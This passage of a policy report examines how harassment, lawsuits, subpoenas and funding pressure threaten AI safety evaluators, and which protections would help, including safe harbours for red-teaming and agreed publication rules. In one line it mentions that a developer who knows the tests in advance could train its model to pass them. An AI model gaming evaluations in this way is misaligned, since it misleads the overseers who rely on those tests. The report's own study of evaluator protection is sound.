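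The rating for government staff is the least certain. The public health laws described earlier show that elected politicians can take away an overseer's powers without anyone threatening its staff. The same could happen to an AI institute, and it would be hard to tell whether hostility towards its staff had contributed.

### The case for low exposure

An AI safety evaluator who has had enough of abuse can probably find another well-paid job, an advantage that county clerks lack. METR offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", according to METR's *Careers*, and its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that it competes directly with those companies for staff. This protects the evaluator much better than the institution, because a researcher with two offers may leave after a month of threats that a clerk with a mortgage and no other offers might put up with for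 years. In the bribes-and-threats model, able people give up a post because they have a well-paid alternative.

Wealthy employers offer more reliable protection. Anthropic and OpenAI can pay for guards and lawyers, and can temporarily move staff to a hotel, as Google did with its executive in Moscow. Organisations with more money than a small nonprofit are also becoming evaluators. Anthropic is working with Accenture, a large consulting firm, and with SecureBio, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. If several organisations learn to run the same evaluation, losing two people at one of them will do less harm. It is unclear how much their work currently overlaps.

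Few members of the public could name an AI evaluator, and this obscurity has probably protected evaluators more than anything else, but it may not last. METR's president testified in September at a Senate hearing on "Rogue AI", so a search for his name now leads to a political event as well as technical papers. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done. Providing those facts is part of an evaluator's job, so avoiding all publicity would reduce oversight capacity.

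Evaluators can also publish under their organisation's name. METR named three authors on its October review but put only its own name on both of its November documents. This makes it harder for a critic to single out whoever wrote a disputed sentence. It offers much less protection against a determined critic, because METR's website names its technical staff, and people inside Anthropic know who the six embedded assessors are.

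Evaluators' exposure is low partly because their findings have rarely done much harm to anyone's interests. In the Belfer Center's count, companies seldom documented a specific response, even to findings of significant risk. A company that can ignore a report has little reason to intimidate the person who wrote it. If evaluators gain the power to delay a release worth billions of dollars, some people will clearly lose from their findings, and the current low level of harassment will be a poor guide to future risk. Attacks on evaluators could then increase, as attacks on Italian mayors did when the mayors became harder to bribe.

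For now, people in most AI oversight roles probably face fewer threats than election officials in big contested counties. So the fourth premise is more accurate about how much damage harassment could do than about how often it is likely to happen.

### Signs that exposure is rising

Hostile articles about METR have so far focused on the organisation, its leaders and its finances. It would be clearly worse if they began to target junior staff, their families or their home addresses. Subpoenas for evaluators' private messages or the identities of their sources would also be a change for the worse, since OpenAI's subpoenas went to its critics and not to the organisations that test its models.

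The motive behind attacks on evaluators' computers is harder to determine. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public AI models and had later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. The attackers may have just wanted free use of the models. An intrusion targeting staff addresses or an unpublished finding would be much stronger evidence of an attempt to intimidate.

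A problem could appear in recruitment before it appears in resignations. If candidates who had accepted similar jobs in the past began to decline them and cited personal safety, evaluators would have evidence that harassment was deterring people from taking these jobs. A rise in resignations alone would be weaker evidence, because AI companies are competing for the same people. A switch from named to collective authorship would also be ambiguous, since an organisation may prefer it for reasons unrelated to fear.

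Softened judgement would be the most important sign that harassment had affected oversight, and the hardest to observe. An evaluator could keep its first private draft of each report, compare it with the published version, and note which findings became milder and why. Changes prompted by new evidence would be harmless. But if findings about one company repeatedly became milder after its supporters attacked the evaluator, while findings about other companies did not, fear would be a plausible explanation. The evaluator might also have softened its findings to keep the access that the company controls, and comparing drafts would not show which explanation was right.

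## Which protections would help

A protection is worth having if it closes at least one of the six channels at a reasonable cost. A security guard may persuade a frightened evaluator to stay in her job, but can't stop a lawsuit or make a funder renew a grant. There is little evidence that any protection works, because hardly anyone has compared people who had a particular protection with similar people who lacked it. The case for most measures therefore rests on how harassment did damage in the older fields.

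### Home addresses

In July 2020, a lawyer killed Daniel, the son of federal judge Esther Salas, and wounded her husband at her New Jersey home. Salas had handled one of the lawyer's cases. New Jersey and Congress then passed laws named after Daniel that let judges demand the removal of their home addresses from websites and from the files of data brokers, which collect and sell personal details. California and Oregon have since let election workers keep their addresses out of some public records. These laws apply to particular public jobs and do not cover testing AI models.

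An evaluator who lives in California can use the state's Delete Act, a more general law that lets any resident ask every registered data broker to delete their personal information with a single request. Brokers had to start acting on these requests in August 2026. The law does not cover information from public government records, so a homeowner's name may still lead to an address.

Paid services that remove people's personal details from data-broker sites are one of the few protections that anyone has tested. In 2024 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tracked 32 volunteers' listings on 13 of these sites. After four months, the services had removed about a third of the listings overall. Volunteers who sent their own requests removed about 70 percent, and the best services did nearly as well, one of them for about $20 a year. Any listing that remains can still be enough for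 a stranger to find someone. The test didn't measure whether removing listings reduces harassment. Removal works best before a controversy starts, because deleting a broker's record doesn't remove an address that someone has already copied to a forum.

Warning the local police in advance can make swatting less dangerous. CSSE's *Local Election Official Survey Shows We Have More Work to Do* (2026), from a committee of American election officials and police, reports that 80 percent of local election officials planned to coordinate with the police this year, up from 62 percent who did in 2024. One in five still felt "not at all prepared" for swatting. The committee recommends that officials and police meet, share information, agree on roles, make a plan and practise it. It calls this method proven because the 2024 elections went smoothly despite hundreds of bomb threats, but it does not compare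 places that used the method with places that didn't. Still, talking to the local police takes an evaluator little effort, and officers who expect a false report may be more careful when one comes.

### What employers can do

*Risky Research*, an Association of Internet Researchers guide by Marwick, Kaufman and colleagues, warns that a scholar can follow all of its advice and still face serious threats. It says universities should stop treating safety as each researcher's responsibility and set up teams that can respond quickly to an attack.

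Since July 2024, California has required most employers to keep a written plan for preventing workplace violence, record incidents and train their staff. The law exempts people who work from a place they choose, and workplaces with fewer than ten people that are closed to the public. It therefore offers little protection to a tester whose harasser comes to her house, or to a watchdog with one employee.

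An employer could go further and promise to have a trained person assess every threat, tell the employee the result, and pay for an alarm, a guard or a hotel where the danger justifies it. The assessment may be as valuable as the guard. Most people in *Under Pressure* who had received violent threats from criminals did not find them credible, and Bondeli's survey suggests that an exaggerated sense of danger can put people off a job. An accurate assessment could therefore prevent some departures. If the threat is real, the employer also learns where to spend money.

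The survey by *Science* showed that few researchers get this kind of help. In interviews reported by Henschel, researchers described their universities' support as minimal and inconsistent, and said that emotional and practical help often came from colleagues instead.

The Berlin workshop named two shared services as examples of good practice. SafeScience, in the Netherlands, takes reports from threatened researchers and advises them. Scicomm Support, in Germany, advises researchers who are attacked over their public work. Neither service appears to have published an evaluation of whether the people it helped stayed in their jobs or kept speaking in public. A count of calls would not show whether the services made a difference, because some callers would have carried on anyway.

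A shared service still makes sense for AI evaluators, because a team of six can't employ its own lawyer, counsellor and threat assessor. Participants at the workshop also suggested that funders make protecting researchers a condition of their grants. If every grant for AI testing included money for security, a small evaluator would not have to choose between hiring a guard and hiring another researcher.

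### Prosecution

The US Justice Department set up a task force in June 2021 to prosecute people who threatened election workers. The department's archived *Election Threats* page lists 20 cases up to October 2024 and leaves out one defendant whom a jury acquitted. Of the twelve defendants sentenced by then, ten got between 30 days and three and a half years in custody, and two got probation or home detention. Five of the 20 cases involved threats or violence against candidates or political parties, not election staff.

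These cases are a tiny share of the threats that election workers reported. Workers referred more than 2,000 threats to the FBI, which led to 100 investigations, 20 people charged and 15 convictions, according to Good Morning America. One reason is that the First Amendment protects a lot of hostile speech. In early Department of Justice figures, only about 11 percent of the contacts that officials reported met the threshold for a federal criminal investigation.

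Prosecution was also often slow. Katelyn Jones threatened a Michigan election official after the 2020 election and was not sentenced until January 2024. An official deciding in 2021 whether to resign could not have known that the case would end in a conviction.

No published study appears to have tested whether the prosecutions deterred anyone. The Brennan Center's surveys can't be used to test this, because they record whether an official has ever received a threat, and the share who have would fall only slowly even if all threats stopped.

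The task force now seems to be inactive. In March 2025, Democratic senators asked the department to keep it, according to Route Fifty's *Democrats push Justice Department to keep Election Threats Task Force amid rollbacks* (2025). A former election security officer for Oregon said the task force "appears to be defunct in practice" and had prosecuted no new cases, according to Raw Story's *Risks of violent election threats skyrocket as Trump DOJ 'dismantles' protections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian investigation. When asked about the task force's status, the department did not answer directly and pointed to recent indictments of foreign nationals for election fraud and identity theft.

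The Public Integrity Section, which led the task force, has not replaced the head of its election crimes branch, according to Spotlight PA (2026). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Cutting Back on State Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has also closed a central command post, ended mandatory election-law training for prosecutors and restricted state officials' access to threat briefings.

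The department has since become a source of pressure itself. On 29 October 2026, days before the midterm elections, it sent election officials across the country new warnings that they could face prosecution. Raw Story's *'Meant to intimidate'* (2026) reports that a federal judge had said the day before that threats against election workers "must stop". A warning about a real offence can be legitimate, but an official who fears the department is unlikely to ask it for protection.

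AI evaluators should not depend on a single national prosecutor. State prosecutors also brought charges over the attack on Sam Altman's home, and a good relationship with the local police would survive a change of government in Washington. Prosecution is essential against someone who is planning violence, but it won't do much about the 99 in 100 reports that don't involve such a person.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas

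Anti-SLAPP laws are meant to end abusive lawsuits before legal costs mount. In California, someone sued for speaking about a public issue can ask the court to strike out the claim at the start. Evidence-gathering then normally stops, and the plaintiff has to show that the claim could succeed. If the plaintiff can't, the court strikes out the claim and the plaintiff pays the defendant's legal fees. In March 2024, a federal judge used this law to strike out part of X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, about eight months after X filed it.

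More than thirty American states have anti-SLAPP laws, but some are much weaker than California's. Congress has not passed a national one, and federal courts disagree about whether to apply the state laws.

The EU's anti-SLAPP directive gave member states until 7 May 2026 to put similar protections into national law. It requires early dismissal of clearly unfounded claims and lets courts make the claimant deposit money towards the defendant's costs. It covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, unless a country goes further. That limit matters less for AI than for many other fields, because an American developer's lawsuit against a German evaluator would be cross-border.

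These laws can also harm people with a good claim. Someone knowingly defamed by an evaluator might need the evaluator's emails to prove it, and could lose the case before seeing them. No published study appears to have compared what researchers publish under strong and weak versions of these laws, so it is unclear how much the laws reduce self-censorship.

Anti-SLAPP laws would have done little about OpenAI's subpoenas. The company had not sued the groups it subpoenaed, so there was no claim against them for a court to dismiss. Federal court rules already require lawyers to avoid placing an undue burden on a subpoena's recipient. A judge can make lawyers who break this rule pay the recipient's costs, but the recipient still needs a lawyer to ask for this.

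Legal defence funds can pay for a lawyer. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund helps climate scientists, and a network of volunteer lawyers advises American election officials. AI evaluators could set up something similar, but a fund cannot make an employer support its staff. A fund for disinformation researchers did not stop universities from closing programmes, and some security researchers' employers retracted work to avoid a legal fight.

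An employer's promise to cover legal costs is at least as important as the money itself. The promise should be in writing before the research begins, cover any work done in good faith, and still apply after the researcher leaves. Researchers would then be less likely to soften their judgements, because they would not have to guess whether they might lose their homes over a critical finding.

Such a promise costs nothing in most years but could bankrupt a small organisation in a bad one. METR has enough money to make it credible, but The Midas Project, which could not buy insurance, does not. Small groups could share the risk. Suppose 40 of them each have a 5 percent chance of a $200,000 legal bill in any year. Together they would face an average of two bills a year, so each group would need to contribute $10,000 annually. In about one year in twenty, they would face five or more bills, costing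 at least $1 million, so the fund would also need a reserve from a foundation.

SB 53 gives some protection to safety researchers inside AI companies. The law bars large developers in California from retaliating against employees who assess or manage serious risks and who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It covers only employees, so an outside evaluator would have to rely on a contract.

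### Safe harbours for testing

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith and follow certain rules. AI companies commonly promise not to sue people who responsibly report ordinary security flaws. It is often less clear whether the promise covers someone who gets a chatbot to deceive its user or explain how to build a weapon, since this can break the company's terms of use without breaching its security.

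In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. OpenAI widened its legal promise to include academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the paper. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs schemes for reporting security flaws, published standard safe-harbour wording for AI research that other companies can adopt.

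An independent red-teamer needs a company to promise both not to sue them and not to ban them from its platform. Marwick and colleagues describe how Facebook sent legal demands to academics who were studying political advertising on its platform and then banned them. A promise not to sue would have removed the legal threat, but the ban would still have ended the project.

Companies reasonably object that a researcher's requests for dangerous instructions look exactly like a criminal's. They could ask researchers to register in advance with a university or another trusted body, which would vouch for them and hear appeals if a company closed an account. This would exclude some capable amateurs unless the body also accepted people without a university post.

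Voluntary promises are weak mainly because the company can withdraw them. The Justice Department could likewise withdraw its 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers under federal computer crime law, because the policy is an instruction to prosecutors and not a statute. A statute would be more reliable, but it would have to define good faith narrowly enough to exclude people who steal data and call it research.

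### Should evaluators have immunity?

Lawmakers could go further and give evaluators immunity, so that no one could sue them over their findings. Dal Bó and colleagues extended their model of bribes and threats to show when immunity reduces corruption and when it protects corrupt officials.

In this version, the group threatens officials with false accusations in court, and the courts may also catch an official who takes a bribe. The courts' effectiveness, θ, is both the share of bribe-takers they catch and the share of false accusations they reject. An official who is caught loses the wage and the bribe. Taking a bribe also has a moral cost, m, whether or not the official is caught. The degree of immunity, i, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

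An official who takes the bribe can expect

(w + b)[1 − θ(1 − i)] − m

and one who refuses can expect

w − (1 − i)(1 − θ)p

Immunity raises both amounts. It protects the corrupt official from a true accusation and the honest one from a false accusation. Which effect is larger depends on the courts. With w = 20, m = 10 and a fixed threat of 10, the smallest bribe that works is as follows:

| Courts | Bribe needed without immunity | Bribe needed with full immunity |
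|---|---|---|
| Weak (θ = 0.1) | 3.3 | 10 |
| Strong (θ = 0.6) | 45 | 10 |

Under full immunity, courts can't punish a corrupt official or frighten an honest one, so the group's bribe only has to cover the moral cost of 10. This triples the bribe needed where courts are weak and greatly reduces it where they are strong. The effect reverses at θ = 0.25 in this example. In the full model, the group also chooses how large a threat to make, but immunity still reduces corruption when courts are weak enough and increases it when they are effective enough.

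Immunity can also improve recruitment. During Argentina's economic collapse in 2002, Mario Blejer, the president of its central bank, asked for legal immunity partly because he was struggling to attract good people to the bank's board. He resigned after Congress refused. Dal Bó and colleagues show that immunity can attract more capable officials even where courts are effective, as long as the pressure group stays active, but it also makes corruption more frequent.

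A developer could bribe an evaluator by hinting at continued access, a contract or a well-paid job in return for a favourable report. If the evaluator had complete immunity, investors or users who lost money because of a false report could not sue, so the evaluator would have less to fear from accepting.

The choice looks different once θ is split into how well courts expose real misconduct and how well they reject false accusations, a refinement that Dal Bó and colleagues mention but do not pursue. Courts in a rich country may be good at the first but so slow to dismiss a baseless suit that the defendant has already paid the lawyers. If they catch 60 percent of bribe-takers but reject only 10 percent of false accusations in time to spare the defendant, the smallest bribe that works is 32.5. Full immunity would cut it to 10, while an anti-SLAPP law that raised the share of false accusations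 rejected in time to 80 percent would increase it to 50. Early dismissal protects honest evaluators without protecting dishonest ones, so it is a better choice than immunity wherever courts can be trusted to tell true accusations from false ones.

### Giving attackers less to gain

In the 2006 model, fewer pressure groups find threats worthwhile when officials have less discretion, meaning they can decide less alone. In the earlier example with ρ = 1, a group made threats only if it had at least 25 at stake. A group with 30 at stake would threaten the official, and the ability of whoever took the job would fall from 20 to 15. If new rules cut the amount the official could give away from 30 to 20, the group would stop, and ability would return to 20. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that limiting the scope for influence may cost less than paying people enough to accept physical danger. Higher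 pay can also lead to more attacks, as it did for mayors in the Italian towns.

An evaluator can limit its own discretion by agreeing on publication rules with the developer before testing starts. The rules could set the publication date, the kinds of information the developer may redact, and the deadline for objections, and could require publication of any result above a certain level of danger. Nobody on the team could then quietly delay or drop a bad result after testing, so there would be less point in threatening them. The rules would also help evaluators resist the ordinary pressure of needing a developer's cooperation. They would require little beyond the time needed to negotiate them.

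Fixing evaluators' methods as rigidly as the publication rules would be a mistake. Dal Bó and colleagues acknowledge that able people may prefer jobs that let them use their judgement. A developer that knows all the tests in advance could also train its model to pass them. Evaluators should be free to investigate anything strange, as long as they have to publish what they find.

Having more than one organisation able to run an important test would also reduce what attackers can gain. Frightening one evaluator into a milder finding achieves little if another is about to publish the accurate one. A second organisation would also make it less likely that departures stop the testing. The team of five in the earlier example had a 16 percent chance of halting in any given year. With two such teams, the chance that both halt in the same year is under 3 percent if they lose people independently.

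A campaign that targets both teams would remove most of this benefit. In the earlier example of a campaign year, each team had a 91 percent chance of halting, so the chance that both halt would be 83 percent. If the campaign reached only one team, each member of the other would have the 10 percent chance of leaving that the example assumed for years without a campaign. That other team would then have about an 8 percent chance of halting, and the chance that both halt would be about 7 percent. A second team therefore helps much more if it is in another country, or has different funders and political enemies. Britain's AISI and an American nonprofit would be a better pair than two nonprofits in Berkeley. Because a second team needs five more people in a field that is already short of them, it makes sense only for the few tests that matter most.

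Until a second team exists, an evaluator can at least make its people easier to replace. Ferrer and colleagues recommend written procedures, mentoring and succession planning for election offices. The same measures would help a testing team, whether its members leave because of threats or for better jobs.

### Money and access

Funding committed for several years is harder to withdraw during a controversy. The cancelled National Science Foundation grants show that a government's promise may not be enough, so the safest arrangement is to place the money with an independent trustee at the start. Three to five years of funding would outlast most public disputes. A poor evaluator would also keep its money, but a review at a fixed date, by people who do not depend on the developers, would limit that problem without letting a funder pull out right after a hostile article.

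When evaluators have a legal right of access, critics gain less by pressing a company to shut them out. The European Commission's power of access under the AI Act, for example, does not depend on a company's goodwill. Opponents could still ask legislators to limit such rights, as they did with American public health powers. Courts offer some protection against governments, as the July 2026 visa ruling showed, but that protection may be temporary.

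No one has tested long-term funding or legal access as a defence against harassment. Both are still worth having, because evaluators lose money and access for many other reasons.

### Anonymity and accountability

Publishing under an organisation's name is easy and makes it harder to single out a junior tester. But if outsiders don't know who wrote a report, they can't check whether an author owns shares in the company being evaluated, used to work there or hopes to work there next. Readers could ask about the marriage between one of METR's investigators and Paul Christiano only because they knew who had led the investigation.

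An independent person could hold the authors' names, check their finances, family ties and past jobs, and publish the results without naming anyone. But in a field as small as AI testing, disclosing that one author is married to a board member would identify that author. It would work better to require that anyone with a conflict of interest serious enough to disclose either sign the report or stay off the project.

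Anonymity also makes it harder to see who keeps making mistakes. Researchers build careers on signed work, so a young tester might lose more by going uncredited than by facing the small risk of abuse. The best compromise is for a senior person to sign each report and answer for it, while junior staff choose whether to add their names. The evaluating organization should keep a full private record of who did what, and show it to a court or regulator that has good reason to ask for it.

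Having one person sign a finding for a whole team concentrates the risk on that person. Yoel Roth became the target for decisions that many people at Twitter had made. An employer that uses this arrangement should therefore spend most of its security budget on the person who signs. It should not rely on secrecy to protect the others, because a software fault or a leak can suddenly reveal their names, as happened to Facebook's moderators.

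### When security teams watch critics

Companies that protect their staff also have to look for threats, and that can turn into monitoring people who have done nothing wrong. Krištopaitytė reported for Cybernews on 10 September 2026 that Anthropic was building a surveillance system to monitor anti-AI activists and that it listed activism as a "global threat". The story followed Boguslaw's investigation in The American Prospect, published the day before.

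In August, Anthropic advertised for a specialist to "identify, assess, track, and investigate global threats", and listed activism among them alongside terrorism, crime and hostile states. In a 2025 podcast, one of Anthropic's security managers described using Samdesk, a service that detects risks from public information, to follow a planned protest in a city where an executive was travelling. Samdesk gave the team an hour's warning that the protest would start early, and the executive used a service entrance to avoid it. Another Anthropic security manager said the aim was to move from reacting to threats to predicting and preventing them.

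Anthropic did not answer Boguslaw's request for comment, but in July it had told The Wall Street Journal that it tracks people whose conduct worries it, whom it calls persons of interest, so that it can notice early if they become more dangerous. The Journal reported that Anthropic was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it later reported to the police. Anthropic's job advertisement *Protective Intelligence Specialist* describes investigations into whether threats to executives and other staff are credible. For that job, Anthropic sought experience with WAVR-21, a structured method for assessing the risk of workplace violence. A later advertisement, *Protective Intelligence Analyst*, similarly refers to physical threats, "persons of concern" and established methods of assessment.

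These sources show that Anthropic monitors protests and keeps track of individuals whose behaviour worries it, but not that it keeps files on people merely for opposing AI, so "a system to track activists" goes further than the published evidence. The company has good reason to look for threats. Ellis and colleagues point out that the intruder in its lobby came only five days after the attack on Altman's home. Knowing when a protest will start is also a normal part of planning a trip.

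Anthropic put activism in a list of threats, next to terrorism. It has not published what makes someone a person of interest, how long it keeps information about them or who can see it. Unless it publishes those rules, a lawful critic can't know whether the company has a file on them, and that uncertainty could discourage people from protesting or testing its models.

Prediction also produces many false alarms, because attackers are rare. Suppose 10,000 people post angry messages about a company and five of them would attack it. A method that identifies four of the five and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else would flag about 104 people, about 100 of whom would not attack.

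Companies also have a reason to report too many people to the police. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* quotes Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University. He has some sympathy for Anthropic because it could face serious liability if it stayed silent and a crime followed, but he warned that as AI companies become "more hated", they will face more pressure to report people who should not be targets. When Anthropic reported the Claude user who said he had a rifle, it refused to show the police his messages. This limited how much of a private conversation it disclosed, but the police could not judge for themselves whether he was joking.

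Oversight is at risk when the same company monitors its critics and decides who may inspect it. A former employee who speaks out, or a red-teamer who attends a protest, could later need the company's approval to join an embedded team. There is no evidence that Anthropic has used security files to decide which evaluators to approve. To prevent this at any company, security staff should open a file on someone only for conduct that suggests violence, stalking or a break-in, never for opinions or lawful protest. They can track when and where a protest will take place without opening files on the people who attend. They should delete each file after a fixed period unless something new happens. Lawyers, lobbyists and the staff who approve evaluators should have no access to the files, and an outside reviewer should check a sample each year.

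### What to do first

The measures below are listed in order of priority for third-party evaluators, the role of greatest concern. Measures rank higher if they close several channels, cost little and don't depend on a friendly government.

1. **A written promise from the employer to pay for legal defence and security, with a shared fund behind it for small groups.** This comes first because cases at universities and security companies suggest that an employer's refusal to defend its staff can end work that the staff would have continued. It addresses departures, softened judgement and institutional withdrawal.
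2. **Publication rules that the evaluator and developer agree before testing.** They are nearly free and make a threat less useful. They rank second because they can't protect anyone from a stranger who makes no demand.
3. **Removal of home addresses, together with a warning to the local police about swatting.** This is cheap, quick and partly tested, but it does nothing about lawsuits or lost funding.
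4. **A second, independent team for each of the most important tests.** Nothing else on the list keeps a test running after several people leave at once. It ranks fourth because it is expensive and takes years to build.
5. **Anti-SLAPP laws and legal safe harbours for good-faith testing.** They would help red-teamers most, and they are safer than immunity. Evaluators can't pass them on their own, however, and existing laws leave gaps.
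6. **Access guaranteed by law and funding fixed for several years.** These could matter more than anything above them if opponents start pressing companies and funders to drop evaluators. They rank lower for now because there is no sign that this has happened to METR, and the laws will take time.
7. **Prosecution of serious threats.** It is indispensable when someone is planning violence, but it reaches very few cases, often comes years late and can stop when a government changes.
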